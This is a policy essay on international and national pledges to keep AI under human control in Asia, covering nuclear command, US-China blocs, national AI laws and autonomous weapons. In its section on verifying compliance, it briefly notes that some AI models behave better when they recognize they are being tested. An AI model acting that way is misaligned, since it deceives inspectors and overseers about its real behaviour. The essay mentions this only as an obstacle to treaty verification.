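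An agreement on crisis communication might guard against false alarms from faulty software better than the Lima sentence does, because a general could ask his counterpart whether a radar signal is a real missile. Xinhua reports, outside its eight numbered items, that the American and Chinese armed forces agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention "as soon as possible". That passage does not mention AI.

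During the visit, Xi said at the White House that the two countries should ensure that the development of AI is "always under human control", according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). Wang Yi's remarks to his American visitors a month later, which referred to both countries' "capability" and "responsibility", closely resembled Xi's. Both men were talking about AI in general.

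Trump told reporters that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes". He said it led China by a year or more, and that he was therefore "not looking to open it up". His position makes joint testing of advanced models unlikely, but the two countries could still make another promise on nuclear decisions, because that would not require either to share its technology.

| Occasion | Form | Human control of AI | AI in nuclear decisions |
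|---|---|---|---|
| Lima, November 2024 | Two governments' separate accounts | Risks and safety of AI, in the fuller accounts | People keep control over the decision |
| Washington, September 2026 | Two governments' separate lists of outcomes | In Xi's own remarks | Not in China's list |
| Wang Yi's meeting, October 2026 | One minister's remarks | Development should stay under human control | Not in the published remarks |
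| Shenzhen, November 2026 | Joint declaration by three leaders | Nothing | Nothing |

### The three leaders in Shenzhen

Trump, Xi and Putin held their first three-way summit alongside the APEC summit, whose main text, the Shenzhen Outlook, is about trade and technology. Nuclear arms were high on the three leaders' agenda because New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons, had expired in February 2026. According to Kang's *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit*, China has more than 600 warheads, while the United States and Russia each have more than 5,000. The Pentagon expects China to have about 1,000 by 2030.

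Unlike at Lima, the leaders agreed on a joint text. All three governments published similar versions, which differed mainly in the order of the countries' names, according to *Trump, Xi, Putin agree to peace declaration, pledge nuclear risk talks* (Ozimek, 2026). Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026) gives the whole declaration, which has four short points. The first three concern reform of the United Nations, petroleum products and the International Criminal Court. In the fourth, the leaders reaffirm that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought", and say their countries "will conduct a dialogue" on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the spread of nuclear weapons.

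The declaration does not mention AI or human control, so the three leaders did not repeat, widen or revoke the Lima pledge. The simplest explanation may be that the declaration was short and there was a separate dialogue on AI. Xi's remarks to the other two presidents, as reported in City News Service's *China, Russia and US Issue Peace Declaration*, do not mention AI either. He did ask for open communication channels and ways of preventing crises, and AP's *Trump meets with Putin and Xi in China* (2026) reports that he wanted these to minimize misjudgments. A faulty AI warning system could cause such misjudgments.

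The promised dialogue could therefore cover AI in nuclear command, and it would include Russia, which was not part of the Lima understanding. But the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) notes that the declaration sets out no steps for managing nuclear risks. The United States and China last met on nuclear arms control in November 2023, and China declined to continue because Washington was sending arms to Taiwan. Washington had broken off talks with Moscow after Russia invaded Ukraine. A new dispute over Taiwan or Ukraine could stop this dialogue too.

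The evidence on how far China will go is mixed. Kang writes that China still wants the United States and Russia to cut their arsenals substantially before it accepts limits. The Arms Control Association observes that Xi left this condition out of the statement China released before the meeting, but a single omission is weak evidence of a new policy. Still, Beijing might find rules about software easier to discuss than warhead numbers, because such rules would not freeze China's arsenal at its smaller size.

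### India, Pakistan and North Korea

Asia's three other nuclear-armed states were not party to the Lima understanding. Their existing rules on who may order a nuclear strike indicate their positions better than anything they have agreed with China.

India's nuclear doctrine, made public in 2003, allows only the civilian political leadership to authorize nuclear retaliation, through the Nuclear Command Authority. This is a rule of human control, though India wrote it to keep the decision away from generals, long before the current debate on AI. Like the Lima sentence, it does not specify what may advise the people who decide.

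Pakistan has linked AI and nuclear danger more directly. Its defence minister, Khawaja Asif, told the Security Council in September 2025 that AI shortens the time for decisions and leaves less room for diplomacy. He also complained that in the fighting of May 2025 one nuclear-armed state, meaning India, had used autonomous munitions and nuclear-capable missiles against another. The Lima pledge does not cover this kind of combination. Missiles fired across the India-Pakistan border would arrive within minutes, so each country has a strong reason to want faster warning software and to fear the other's.

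In March 2022 India accidentally fired an unarmed cruise missile that landed in Pakistan. Pakistan did not retaliate, and India later dismissed three officers. AI played no part, but the accident would have been more dangerous if Pakistan had been using a system trained to treat any fast object from the east as an attack.

North Korea's rule on nuclear use is the hardest to reconcile with human control. A law it adopted in September 2022 gives Kim Jong Un command of its nuclear forces and provides that if an enemy attack endangers the command system, a nuclear strike will follow "automatically and immediately". This may only mean that officers have orders to fire without waiting for Kim, with no computer involved. But a small state that fears losing its leader in the first hour of a war is the most likely to want a machine that can retaliate in his place.

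China is well placed to raise the subject with these governments, since it is Pakistan's main arms supplier and North Korea's largest trading partner. A private warning to Islamabad or Pyongyang would probably not become public. The public record is clearer for India, because Chinese and Indian accounts of their leaders' meetings in 2024 and 2025 do not mention AI safety. If China wanted to extend the Lima sentence to its neighbours, Pakistan would be the easiest to start with, given Asif's complaint and the two countries' close relations.

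In late 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution on the risks of building AI into the command, control and communications systems of nuclear weapons. Well over 100 states voted for it and more than 40 abstained. These totals don't show how Asia's nuclear-armed states voted.

### Does an unverified sentence help?

Critics can say that the Lima pledge required little of leaders, who want to keep the launch decision anyway, and that two years later the two governments had agreed nothing further on the basis of it. It might also do harm if people concluded from the headlines that AI no longer had a role in nuclear decisions, when it could still supply most of the information behind them.

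Defenders of the pledge can point to the effort it took. GZERO's *China says no to AI-powered nukes* (2024) reports that the presidents agreed after months of resistance, presumably from Beijing, because American officials had been publicly urging China and Russia to make such a commitment since the spring. China's long delay would be odd if the sentence required no real concession. However, China generally avoids nuclear arms control with countries that have far larger arsenals, and may have disliked the precedent more than the content. Lowy Institute's *Reading between the lines* regards the nuclear sentence as the one notable development in the American account, which otherwise largely repeated the previous year's.

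In Shenzhen, the three leaders repeated a statement that Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev had agreed on in 1985, that nobody can win a nuclear war. The 1985 agreement included no means of verification. Two years later, Reagan and Gorbachev signed a treaty that abolished a whole class of missiles and let each side inspect the other's sites. The statement gave both leaders a public position that their negotiators could refer to, though it did not cause the treaty. The leaders of the five nuclear powers recognized under the Non-Proliferation Treaty repeated it in January 2022. Russia, one of the five, invaded Ukraine the next month and then made nuclear threats. The statement seems to have helped only when the leaders already wanted to reduce the danger.

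The Lima pledge might constrain a government tempted to build a system for automatic retaliation. Such a system deters an enemy only if the enemy knows about it, so a state that built one as a deterrent would have to reveal at least part of it and publicly contradict its promise. The other side could then object before anyone used the system. The same constraint doesn't apply to AI used for warning and advice, because a government gains nothing by announcing that an AI program now briefs its president. The pledge is therefore most useful against automatic launch, which is probably the less likely danger.

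India and Pakistan have shown that rivals can keep a small, specific nuclear promise. Under a 1988 agreement not to attack each other's nuclear sites, they have exchanged lists of those sites every January since 1992, through several crises. Anyone can see whether the lists were exchanged, though neither country can be sure that the other's is complete.

The United States and China could supplement their Lima pledge without opening their command centres. Once a year, each could describe which people must approve a warning before it reaches the president and how it tests the software involved. Each could also carry out a "fail-safe" review, in which a government searches its own nuclear command system for ways that an error or an intruder could cause a launch. Congress ordered one for American forces in 2021. Even if neither side fully believed the other's account, having to describe its safeguards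 every year would push each government to make sure it had them.

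## Why are so few pledges binding, and do they change what states do?

Rivalry between the United States and China, the usual explanation, accounts for much of the weakness of international promises about AI. But governments on the same side have not bound each other to keep AI under control either, so there must be other causes. ASEAN's habits, poorer states' priorities, the difficulty of inspecting software and the wording of definitions all play some part. Whether the pledges change what states do is a separate question, because a government can keep a promise that no court would enforce, or pass a strict law without having promised anything abroad.

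### The pressure to choose sides

The US State Department launched Pax Silica on 12 December 2025 to secure the supply of chips, minerals, energy and other inputs that AI depends on. *The Pax Silica Declaration by countries attending the Pax Silica Summit* (2025), from Australia's Department of Industry, lists seven original signatories, including Japan, South Korea and Singapore. India became the tenth in February 2026. ITIF (2026), a Washington think tank, counted 25 by August, although The Straits Times reported 24 members a month later.

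From early on, Washington tied the Pax Silica coalition to light regulation as well as supply chains. When India joined, the two governments committed to "pro-innovation" rules, which *United States and India sign Pax Silica Declaration* (News India Times, 2026) contrasts with "restrictive, fear-based regulatory regimes". In June 2026, 35 governments signed a looser text, the *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership*, published by Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. They "aim to champion a pro-growth regulatory environment" and "plan to deepen cooperation" on supply chains. The terms "safety" and "human control" do not appear in the statement.

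On 15 November 2026, three days before Trump was due in Shenzhen, ten governments signed the San Francisco Declaration on the Secure Foundations of Enduring Prosperity. The signatories were India, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, the United States, Australia, Britain, Israel, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, which were the first ten members of Pax Silica. Later members such as Kazakhstan and the Philippines did not sign, perhaps only because the occasion was a retreat for founders.

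The official text, reproduced in Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026), follows the State Department's advice on avoiding legal duties. The signatories call themselves "participants" and "declare our common understanding" that they must protect certain foundations of their economies. *Beijing Bristles As US, 9 Allies Sign AI Supply Chain Pact* (Tseng, 2026) lists these as sensitive technologies, including the components of AI supply chains, and critical infrastructure such as ports, power systems and digital platforms. A technology counts as sensitive if acquiring it could give "hostile actors" a meaningful military or intelligence advantage, or undue economic leverage over the signatories.

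The declaration uses the word "control" where the participants say they want to enforce their policies against "undue access, influence, or control", meaning control by a hostile outsider. Beijing's chip designers use "controllability" in much the same way when they talk about supply. Of the five proposed working groups, the closest to AI safety is the one on "SI security and resilience". SI is short for super intelligence, and a footnote allows for signatories who still call it AI. *Omran Sharaf participates in Pax Silica Founders Retreat in San Francisco* (2026), from the United Arab Emirates' state news agency, WAM, describes a discussion at the retreat with the security company CrowdStrike on protecting models. That suggests the organizers were thinking mostly of intruders, though a group on security could also take up models that escape human control.

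Washington's attitude to countries that also work with China hardened during the year. In January Jacob Helberg, the American official who designed Pax Silica, said he was not interested in a "purity test" (Wong, Babic and Ilovski, 2026, *ASEAN can still hedge between America and China on AI*). By August the State Department had drafted a letter warning the 35 signatories of the June statement that membership "cannot be held alongside membership in duplicative initiatives" with conflicting expectations (Reuters report in The Business Times, *‘Can’t have it both ways’*). The draft was undated and did not name China, and Reuters could not find out when Washington meant to send it. In October the department said publicly that a country "substantively engaging" in rival initiatives could not also count as a trusted member of the coalition (The Korea Times, 2026, *As US and China form AI blocs,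 countries are increasingly torn*).

Besides reportedly offering "exclusive privileges" to founders of WAICO, China ran a lobbying campaign that reached senior levels of government, according to a South China Morning Post report relayed by UDN. According to the same report, American officials complained privately to Southeast Asian counterparts about countries that had joined. Both accounts rely on unnamed sources. Dylan Loh, a foreign policy scholar in Singapore, thinks the pressure is not new but finds China and the United States "much more prepared to do so publicly", according to NTU (2026), his university.

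Beijing publicly presents itself as open to all countries. Foreign Ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning responded to the San Francisco Declaration the next day by objecting to "exclusive groupings", a phrase close to one in China's 2023 Initiative. In November China's ambassador in Washington, Xie Feng, invited the United States to join WAICO, according to UA.News' *China calls on US to join Waico ahead of APEC summit*. The invitation carried little risk, since Washington was telling its own partners not to join.

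The pressure has had mixed results. In September, The Jakarta Post's *ASEAN must navigate US-China AI rivalry* (2026) listed seven ASEAN members in WAICO and two, Singapore and the Philippines, in Pax Silica, with none in both. Outside ASEAN, Kazakhstan joined Pax Silica in June and WAICO three weeks later, and The Korea Times still described it as a member of both in late October. Mari Pangestu, vice chair of Indonesia's National Economic Council, said her country "should be able to be part of both".

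This rivalry may help explain why pledges on human control are not binding. It clearly makes a joint rule harder to agree on, because each power fears that it would obey and the other would not. It also makes membership in a technical body a test of loyalty, so an Indonesian minister who wants shared safety tests with both powers first has to explain whose side Indonesia is on.

Mistrust between Washington and Beijing is probably not the main reason so few pledges are binding. Pax Silica is non-binding too, although Japan, Australia and Britain are not rivals. American allies have concluded an AI safety treaty among themselves only through the Council of Europe, whose convention Japan has signed, and it sets no technical test. Rivals do sign treaties. The United States and the Soviet Union signed their first agreements limiting nuclear weapons and missile defences in 1972, while they were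 arming opposite sides in Vietnam, because they feared each other's weapons enough to want limits on both sides. Washington and Beijing now seem to fear falling behind more than losing control of AI, though a serious accident could change that.

The US also has an objection that has little to do with China. The June statement and the Indian announcement treat regulation itself as an obstacle to growth, and a US government that holds this view would presumably resist binding rules even if China were not part of the negotiation.

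### Consensus, access and inspection

ASEAN's members decide by consensus, so a binding rule on AI would need all eleven to agree. They also avoid interfering in each other's affairs, and a rule with inspectors would let outsiders into government offices and company laboratories. Asia Society, a New York-based institution, thinks the region is too fragmented, and the timetable for ASEAN's digital economy agreement too slow, for members to use that agreement to bargain as a group over Pax Silica.

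Despite ASEAN's habits, all ten states then in Southeast Asia signed a strict arms control treaty, the Bangkok Treaty, in December 1995. It entered into force in 1997 and bans them from developing, acquiring or stationing nuclear weapons. Members must accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency, and one member may ask for a fact-finding mission to another. None of them had nuclear weapons or much prospect of getting them, so they gave up little by agreeing to the ban. They mainly wanted to keep the great powers' weapons away.

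ASEAN's treaty on smoke from forest fires placed a heavier burden on Indonesia, where most of the fires burn, than on other members. Governments signed it in 2002, after fires had repeatedly covered Singapore and Malaysia in haze. Indonesia ratified it only in 2014, and it has no penalties. Deciding by consensus therefore seems to allow treaties, but to affect how demanding they are and who joins late. No ASEAN member builds frontier models, so AI is closer to the nuclear case than to the haze. Members would give up little by banning AI from some tasks, for instance by requiring a person to approve any shutdown of a power grid, but none appears to have proposed this.

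Poorer states' wish for access better explains what they have asked for. Xi promised developing countries 5,000 places in AI training and seminars over five years, according to Financial Express' *What is WAICO?*. Split evenly among the 37 WAICO signatories other than China, that would be about 27 places a year each, but the offer is to developing countries in general. The Korea Times describes a larger effort, citing the research group AidData, which found Chinese official grants and loans for AI projects in at least 77 low- and middle-income countries.

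A government that hopes for such help has little reason to irritate the donor by demanding safety tests. It also has reason to worry about losing access to foreign models. In June 2026 Washington ordered the American company Anthropic to restrict its newest models to US nationals, and later lifted the order. Wong and colleagues regard this as proof that the United States can cut other countries off whenever it wants. Reuters reports that Beijing is also considering limits on foreign access to some of China's best models.

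But the promise of access can also persuade states to accept limits. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, states without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them. In return, the treaty recognized their right to peaceful nuclear technology and required richer members to help. An AI agreement could similarly offer computing power or training to states that accept a testing rule. China is better placed than any other state to propose this because it already supplies training, but it has not asked for such a rule in return. The desire for access explains even less about domestic law. Vietnam is far poorer than Japan and badly wants foreign technology, yet its AI law is stricter than Japan's.

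The objection engineers raise most readily is that compliance with an AI treaty would be hard to verify. Satellites can spot a missile silo, but a company can copy a trained model onto a few drives and move it across a border unnoticed. Even an inspector with full access could be misled, because some models now behave better when they recognize a test. A state that kept an AI treaty might therefore never find out that its rival was breaking it.

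Governments have signed binding treaties before without any means of checking compliance. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, whose parties include China, India, Pakistan, Japan and both Koreas, has no inspectors. The Soviet Union joined and secretly built an enormous germ weapons programme, and in 2001 the United States rejected a draft inspection system. This history is a good reason for caution about unverified treaties, but it also shows that states are sometimes willing to make them.

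Training the largest models is also easier to observe than other parts of AI, because it takes warehouses of specialized chips and as much electricity as a city uses. On the day of the San Francisco signing, the US Commerce Department issued a rule meant to keep companies with headquarters in China from using advanced American chips through data centres in third countries. Enforcing it requires knowing who is renting the machines. The Straits Times' *US chip curbs put South-east Asia’s data centre ambitions to the test* describes how the region drew billions of dollars in pledged investment, partly by doing business with both the United States and China. If its data centres must now identify their customers to comply with American trade rules, a regulator could use the same records to see when a customer was training an unusually large model. So far governments have wanted this information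 in order to deny chips to a competitor.

### Human oversight in national law

Asian governments that have made human oversight compulsory have done so through domestic rules. These rules differ in strength, and the table shows what each one requires and whether its drafters named an international pledge as their source.

| State | Main rule | Duty of human oversight | Penalty | International source |
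|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | Personal Information Protection Law, in force since 2021 | People may refuse a decision that greatly affects them if a program made it alone | In serious cases, up to 5% of annual turnover | None named |
| South Korea | AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026 | Operators must have people supervise "high-impact" systems | Up to 30 million won (about $20,000), with no fines for at least the first year | None named |
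| Vietnam | AI law, in force since March 2026 | People must keep control and be able to intervene | Fines under separate decrees | None named |
| Kazakhstan | AI law, in force since January 2026 | Principle that people decide freely; bans on some manipulative systems | Administrative fines | None named |
| Japan | AI Promotion Act, 2025 | None | None | Guidelines should follow the intent of "international norms" |

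China still has no general AI law, so its rules come from several laws and orders. The privacy law comes closest to ordinary human oversight by letting people refuse decisions made entirely by machine. A bank customer denied a loan by a program, for example, can ask for an explanation and reject the decision. A 2022 regulation on recommendation algorithms also requires "manual intervention", but to make sure that prominent pages display content in line with "mainstream values". Research ethics rules that took effect in December 2023 require experts to carry out a second review of projects on highly autonomous decision systems where safety or health is at risk. All three are binding, and officials finished writing them before Xi announced the Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023.

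South Korea's lawmakers also started early. A parliamentary subcommittee approved an AI bill in February 2023, nine months before Bletchley, though the National Assembly passed the final Act only in December 2024. Seoul hosted the second global AI summit between those dates. The Act's duty to manage the risks of models trained with very large amounts of computing power resembles what companies promised there, so the summit may have influenced it. The oversight duty looks more like the one in the European Union's AI Act, which also singles out high-risk uses and requires people to supervise them. The Korean fines would matter little to a large company, and an operator that neglects supervision is fined only if it ignores an order to correct the fault.

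Vietnam has the strongest wording. Its law provides that AI serves people without replacing their authority and responsibility, and that people keep control over the decisions and actions of AI systems and can intervene in them. When Hoang Minh spoke of "human authority and responsibility" in Nanning in September 2026, he was nearly quoting the statute. The language went from national law to a regional meeting, rather than the reverse, and no partner there was obliged to adopt it. How much the Vietnamese principle constrains anybody depends on the decrees and on officials' willingness to apply it to a ministry's own software, but people can at least cite it in a complaint.

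The Kazakh law is more general. Its principles include people's well-being and their free will in making decisions. It bans systems that manipulate people without their awareness and makes owners responsible for managing risks. Ratified treaties normally take precedence over Kazakh statutes, so a safety rule in WAICO's founding agreement could override domestic law, but the published summaries of that agreement contain no such rule.

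Of the five, only Japan has a statute that refers to international norms. Its 2025 Act directs the government to prepare guidelines in keeping with the intent of those norms, which almost certainly include the G7's Hiroshima process, since Japan led it. Officials had already added the Hiroshima code for advanced AI to their guidelines for business in April 2024, so a non-binding international text did reach Japanese companies, but as non-binding guidance. The Act itself has no fines. In Boston Global Forum's *From Hiroshima to the AI Age* (2026), the former digital minister Taira Masaaki defends Japan's aim to be the most AI-friendly country but warns that openness cannot balance innovation and safety without global rules that include China.

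In September 2024, the Chinese standards committee TC260 wrote that it had prepared its first AI safety framework to implement the Global AI Governance Initiative. The framework shapes national standards, and if China completes the mandatory standard on agent safety that it has begun, a legal duty on Chinese companies could be traced back to Xi's announcement of the Initiative. That would be the best evidence that a Chinese pledge changed something. But China would be implementing its own policy, and Cambodia's welcome for the Initiative and the UN's circulation of it would have contributed nothing.

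### Weapons that armies already have

The explanation most specific to the military pledges is that states define the weapons they would restrict in ways that exclude their own. China's proposed ban on autonomous weapons would apply only to a system with all five of the traits it lists, including lethality and the ability to learn. This leaves out the Israeli-made Harpy, which an army launches toward an area, where it circles, searches for radar signals and dives on the source. The original version had no link to an operator, so nobody could approve the target or call off the attack. China bought Harpies in the 1990s and later produced a similar weapon. India and South Korea also bought them.

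The Harpy is lethal, autonomous and impossible to stop, but China's ban would not cover it because it attacks only radars and does not learn. It would not count as "acceptable" under China's test either, because no one can suspend it. South Korea's preferred approach, which restates existing law, could also allow the Harpy, provided that commanders use it where an active radar almost certainly belongs to the enemy. A radar beside a hospital would still be a problem, because the weapon cannot take the hospital into account.

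This explanation is incomplete. A government that can define a ban to exempt everything it owns loses nothing by making the ban binding, so one would expect such governments to favour treaties. China does support a treaty in principle on those terms, but it has not accepted the kind of ban others want, which would cover real weapons. Both sides therefore say they favour binding law, but no such law has been agreed. Because decisions in Geneva require consensus, governments that dislike both versions, such as Russia and the United States, can wait rather than accept either.

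The published evidence on other systems is patchy, because armies advertise what a weapon can do and keep their rules for using it secret.

| System | State | What it does by itself | What a person does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harpy, original version | Bought by China, India and South Korea | Searches for radars and attacks them | Chooses the area and time of launch |
| Drone swarm shown on television, January 2026 | China | Drones coordinate their flight and tasks | One soldier supervises more than 200 |
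| Nagastra-1 loitering munition | India | Flies to an area and circles | Can call off the attack and recover the munition by parachute |
| Super aEgis II gun turret | South Korea | Detects and tracks people at long range | Enters a password before it can fire |

China's diplomats say weapons must stay "under human control", but China's swarm test meets that standard only in the loosest sense, because one soldier could not weigh every drone's target separately. The broadcast did not show how the operator authorizes an attack, and a person might approve a whole swarm's targets as a group. China would probably regard that as control, since the operator can suspend the mission. China's exports are also a problem for its position. In 2019 Mark Esper, then US defense secretary, said Chinese manufacturers were selling drones advertised as fully autonomous, including for lethal strikes. He had an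 interest in saying so, and the advertising does not prove that the drones work as described.

Civilian AI models can also be put to military use. In October 2025 Reuters reported that the Chinese state arms maker Norinco had shown a military vehicle that used a DeepSeek model and could carry out combat support on its own. WAICO deals only with civilian uses, but any member's army could use an open model that WAICO helps to spread in a similar vehicle.

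India has resisted a new treaty on autonomous weapons, but its army bought the Nagastra-1, a munition that would be acceptable under China's own definition. The army's reasons were presumably practical, since the operator can abort an attack to avoid hitting a bus that drives into view, and can then reuse the munition. In October 2024 India's defence ministry also published a framework for judging whether military AI is trustworthy, based on criteria including reliability, safety and transparency. The framework is national guidance and gives other states no rights.

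South Korea offers the clearest evidence of what makes people add human control to a weapon. The turret's maker, DoDAAM, told the BBC in 2015 that its first version could fire automatically and that every customer had asked for safeguards, which is why it has the password. The buyers, who would have to answer for civilian deaths, brought this about without a summit. Three years later, more than 50 researchers abroad announced a boycott of KAIST, a leading South Korean university, over a laboratory it had opened with the arms company Hanwha. They called off the boycott within days, after KAIST's president promised that the university would not develop autonomous weapons lacking "meaningful human control". Campaigners had used that phrase in Geneva, so the diplomatic debate did shape a promise by an institution that builds the technology. The promise is voluntary and covers only one university.

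None of this shows that the military pledges made since 2023 have changed any weapons purchase in China, India or South Korea. An army might not announce that it had cancelled a weapon because of them. But the known safeguards have other causes, and the weapons that fit the pledges least, such as the Harpy, were in service long before the pledges were made.

### Do soft texts lead to law or replace it?

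People who defend non-binding texts often cite space law. In 1963 the UN General Assembly adopted two non-binding resolutions, one asking states not to put nuclear weapons in orbit and one setting out principles for the use of space. Within four years the United States, the Soviet Union and many others had turned most of the resolutions' content into the binding Outer Space Treaty, which entered into force in October 1967 and still applies. The resolutions gave negotiators agreed wording and showed that both superpowers could accept it.

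Conditions were favourable, however, because neither superpower had put a nuclear weapon in orbit or saw much advantage in doing so. Missiles on the ground were cheaper and more accurate, and each side could give up the idea if the other did. Among today's AI pledges, the Lima sentence on the decision to use nuclear weapons is the most similar, because few leaders want to surrender that decision. A pledge to keep all AI under human control lacks this advantage. It would restrict products that companies are selling now, and governments have not settled what it means.

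Cyber espionage is a closer comparison because it involves both software and China. In September 2015 Xi and President Barack Obama agreed that neither government would steal business secrets through computer intrusions for commercial gain. China made similar promises to Britain and the G20. In June 2016 the American security firm FireEye reported a sharp fall in intrusions by 72 groups that it linked to China. The agreement with the United States was not legally binding, but it apparently changed behaviour, and outsiders could observe the change.

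The agreement may not have caused the fall, which in FireEye's own figures began in mid-2014, more than a year earlier. American indictments of Chinese officers, reforms in the Chinese armed forces and the threat of sanctions may explain it better. By late 2018 American officials were accusing China of breaking the promise. They could do so only because the two presidents had named the forbidden act, and companies that investigate break-ins could compare it with what they found. If Xi and Trump had agreed in September 2026 that neither country's laboratories would release a model that fails a shutdown test, researchers could check the open models within days.

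The wider rules on state behaviour online were still voluntary in 2026. UN members endorsed eleven norms in 2015, including one against damaging other countries' critical infrastructure, and the UN now has a permanent body to discuss them. China sent that body a position paper in July 2026, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *China's AI alliance keeps growing, just as Washington tells countries to choose* (2026). The paper's main theme is that every country may choose its own path in digital technology, and a state that holds this view can keep accepting voluntary norms while declining each treaty.

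Critics of non-binding declarations think their real function is to let leaders announce progress and to let opponents of a treaty argue afterwards that the problem is already being dealt with. The South China Sea is the closest example for these governments. In 2002 ASEAN and China signed a non-binding declaration on conduct there, which anticipated a code of conduct. They were still negotiating the code in November 2026, and in the meantime China had built and armed artificial islands. The declaration may have kept alive talks that would otherwise have collapsed, so it is not clear that it delayed the code, but it did not prevent the conduct that the code was supposed to prevent.

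Something similar happened in the autonomous weapons talks. In 2019 the members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons adopted eleven guiding principles, one of which keeps people responsible for decisions on the use of weapons. Treaty supporters hoped the principles would lead to negotiations, but opponents could say that the convention had dealt with the matter. The members did not order a draft instrument until November 2026, and they left its legal form open.

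Some non-binding agreements affect what states do without becoming treaties. Governments founded the Wassenaar Arrangement in 1996 to coordinate export controls on arms and on civilian goods with military uses. Its commitments are political, but members put its lists into their own export laws, and a company that ignores them can face prosecution at home. The Star's *Wassenaar Arrangement* (2026) reports that the group has grown from 33 members to 42, with India the latest to join, at the end of 2017. Members have to report arms transfers, as well as any listed goods they transfer or refuse to transfer to non-members. China is not a member, and the listed goods include the lithography machines that make chips.

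Pax Silica may follow the same course. Its declarations are not binding, but the United States backs them with export rules that are, and within a year of its launch the founders were discussing what working groups could deliver in six months. An Asian agreement on human control could work the same way. Governments would agree informally on one test, such as whether an AI agent stops when ordered to, and each would write it into its own law, with its own fines. South Korea and Vietnam could add the test to their existing statutes, and China could add it to its mandatory standard on agents. The governments would not have to inspect each other, and a company that failed the test in Vietnam could expect questions in South Korea.
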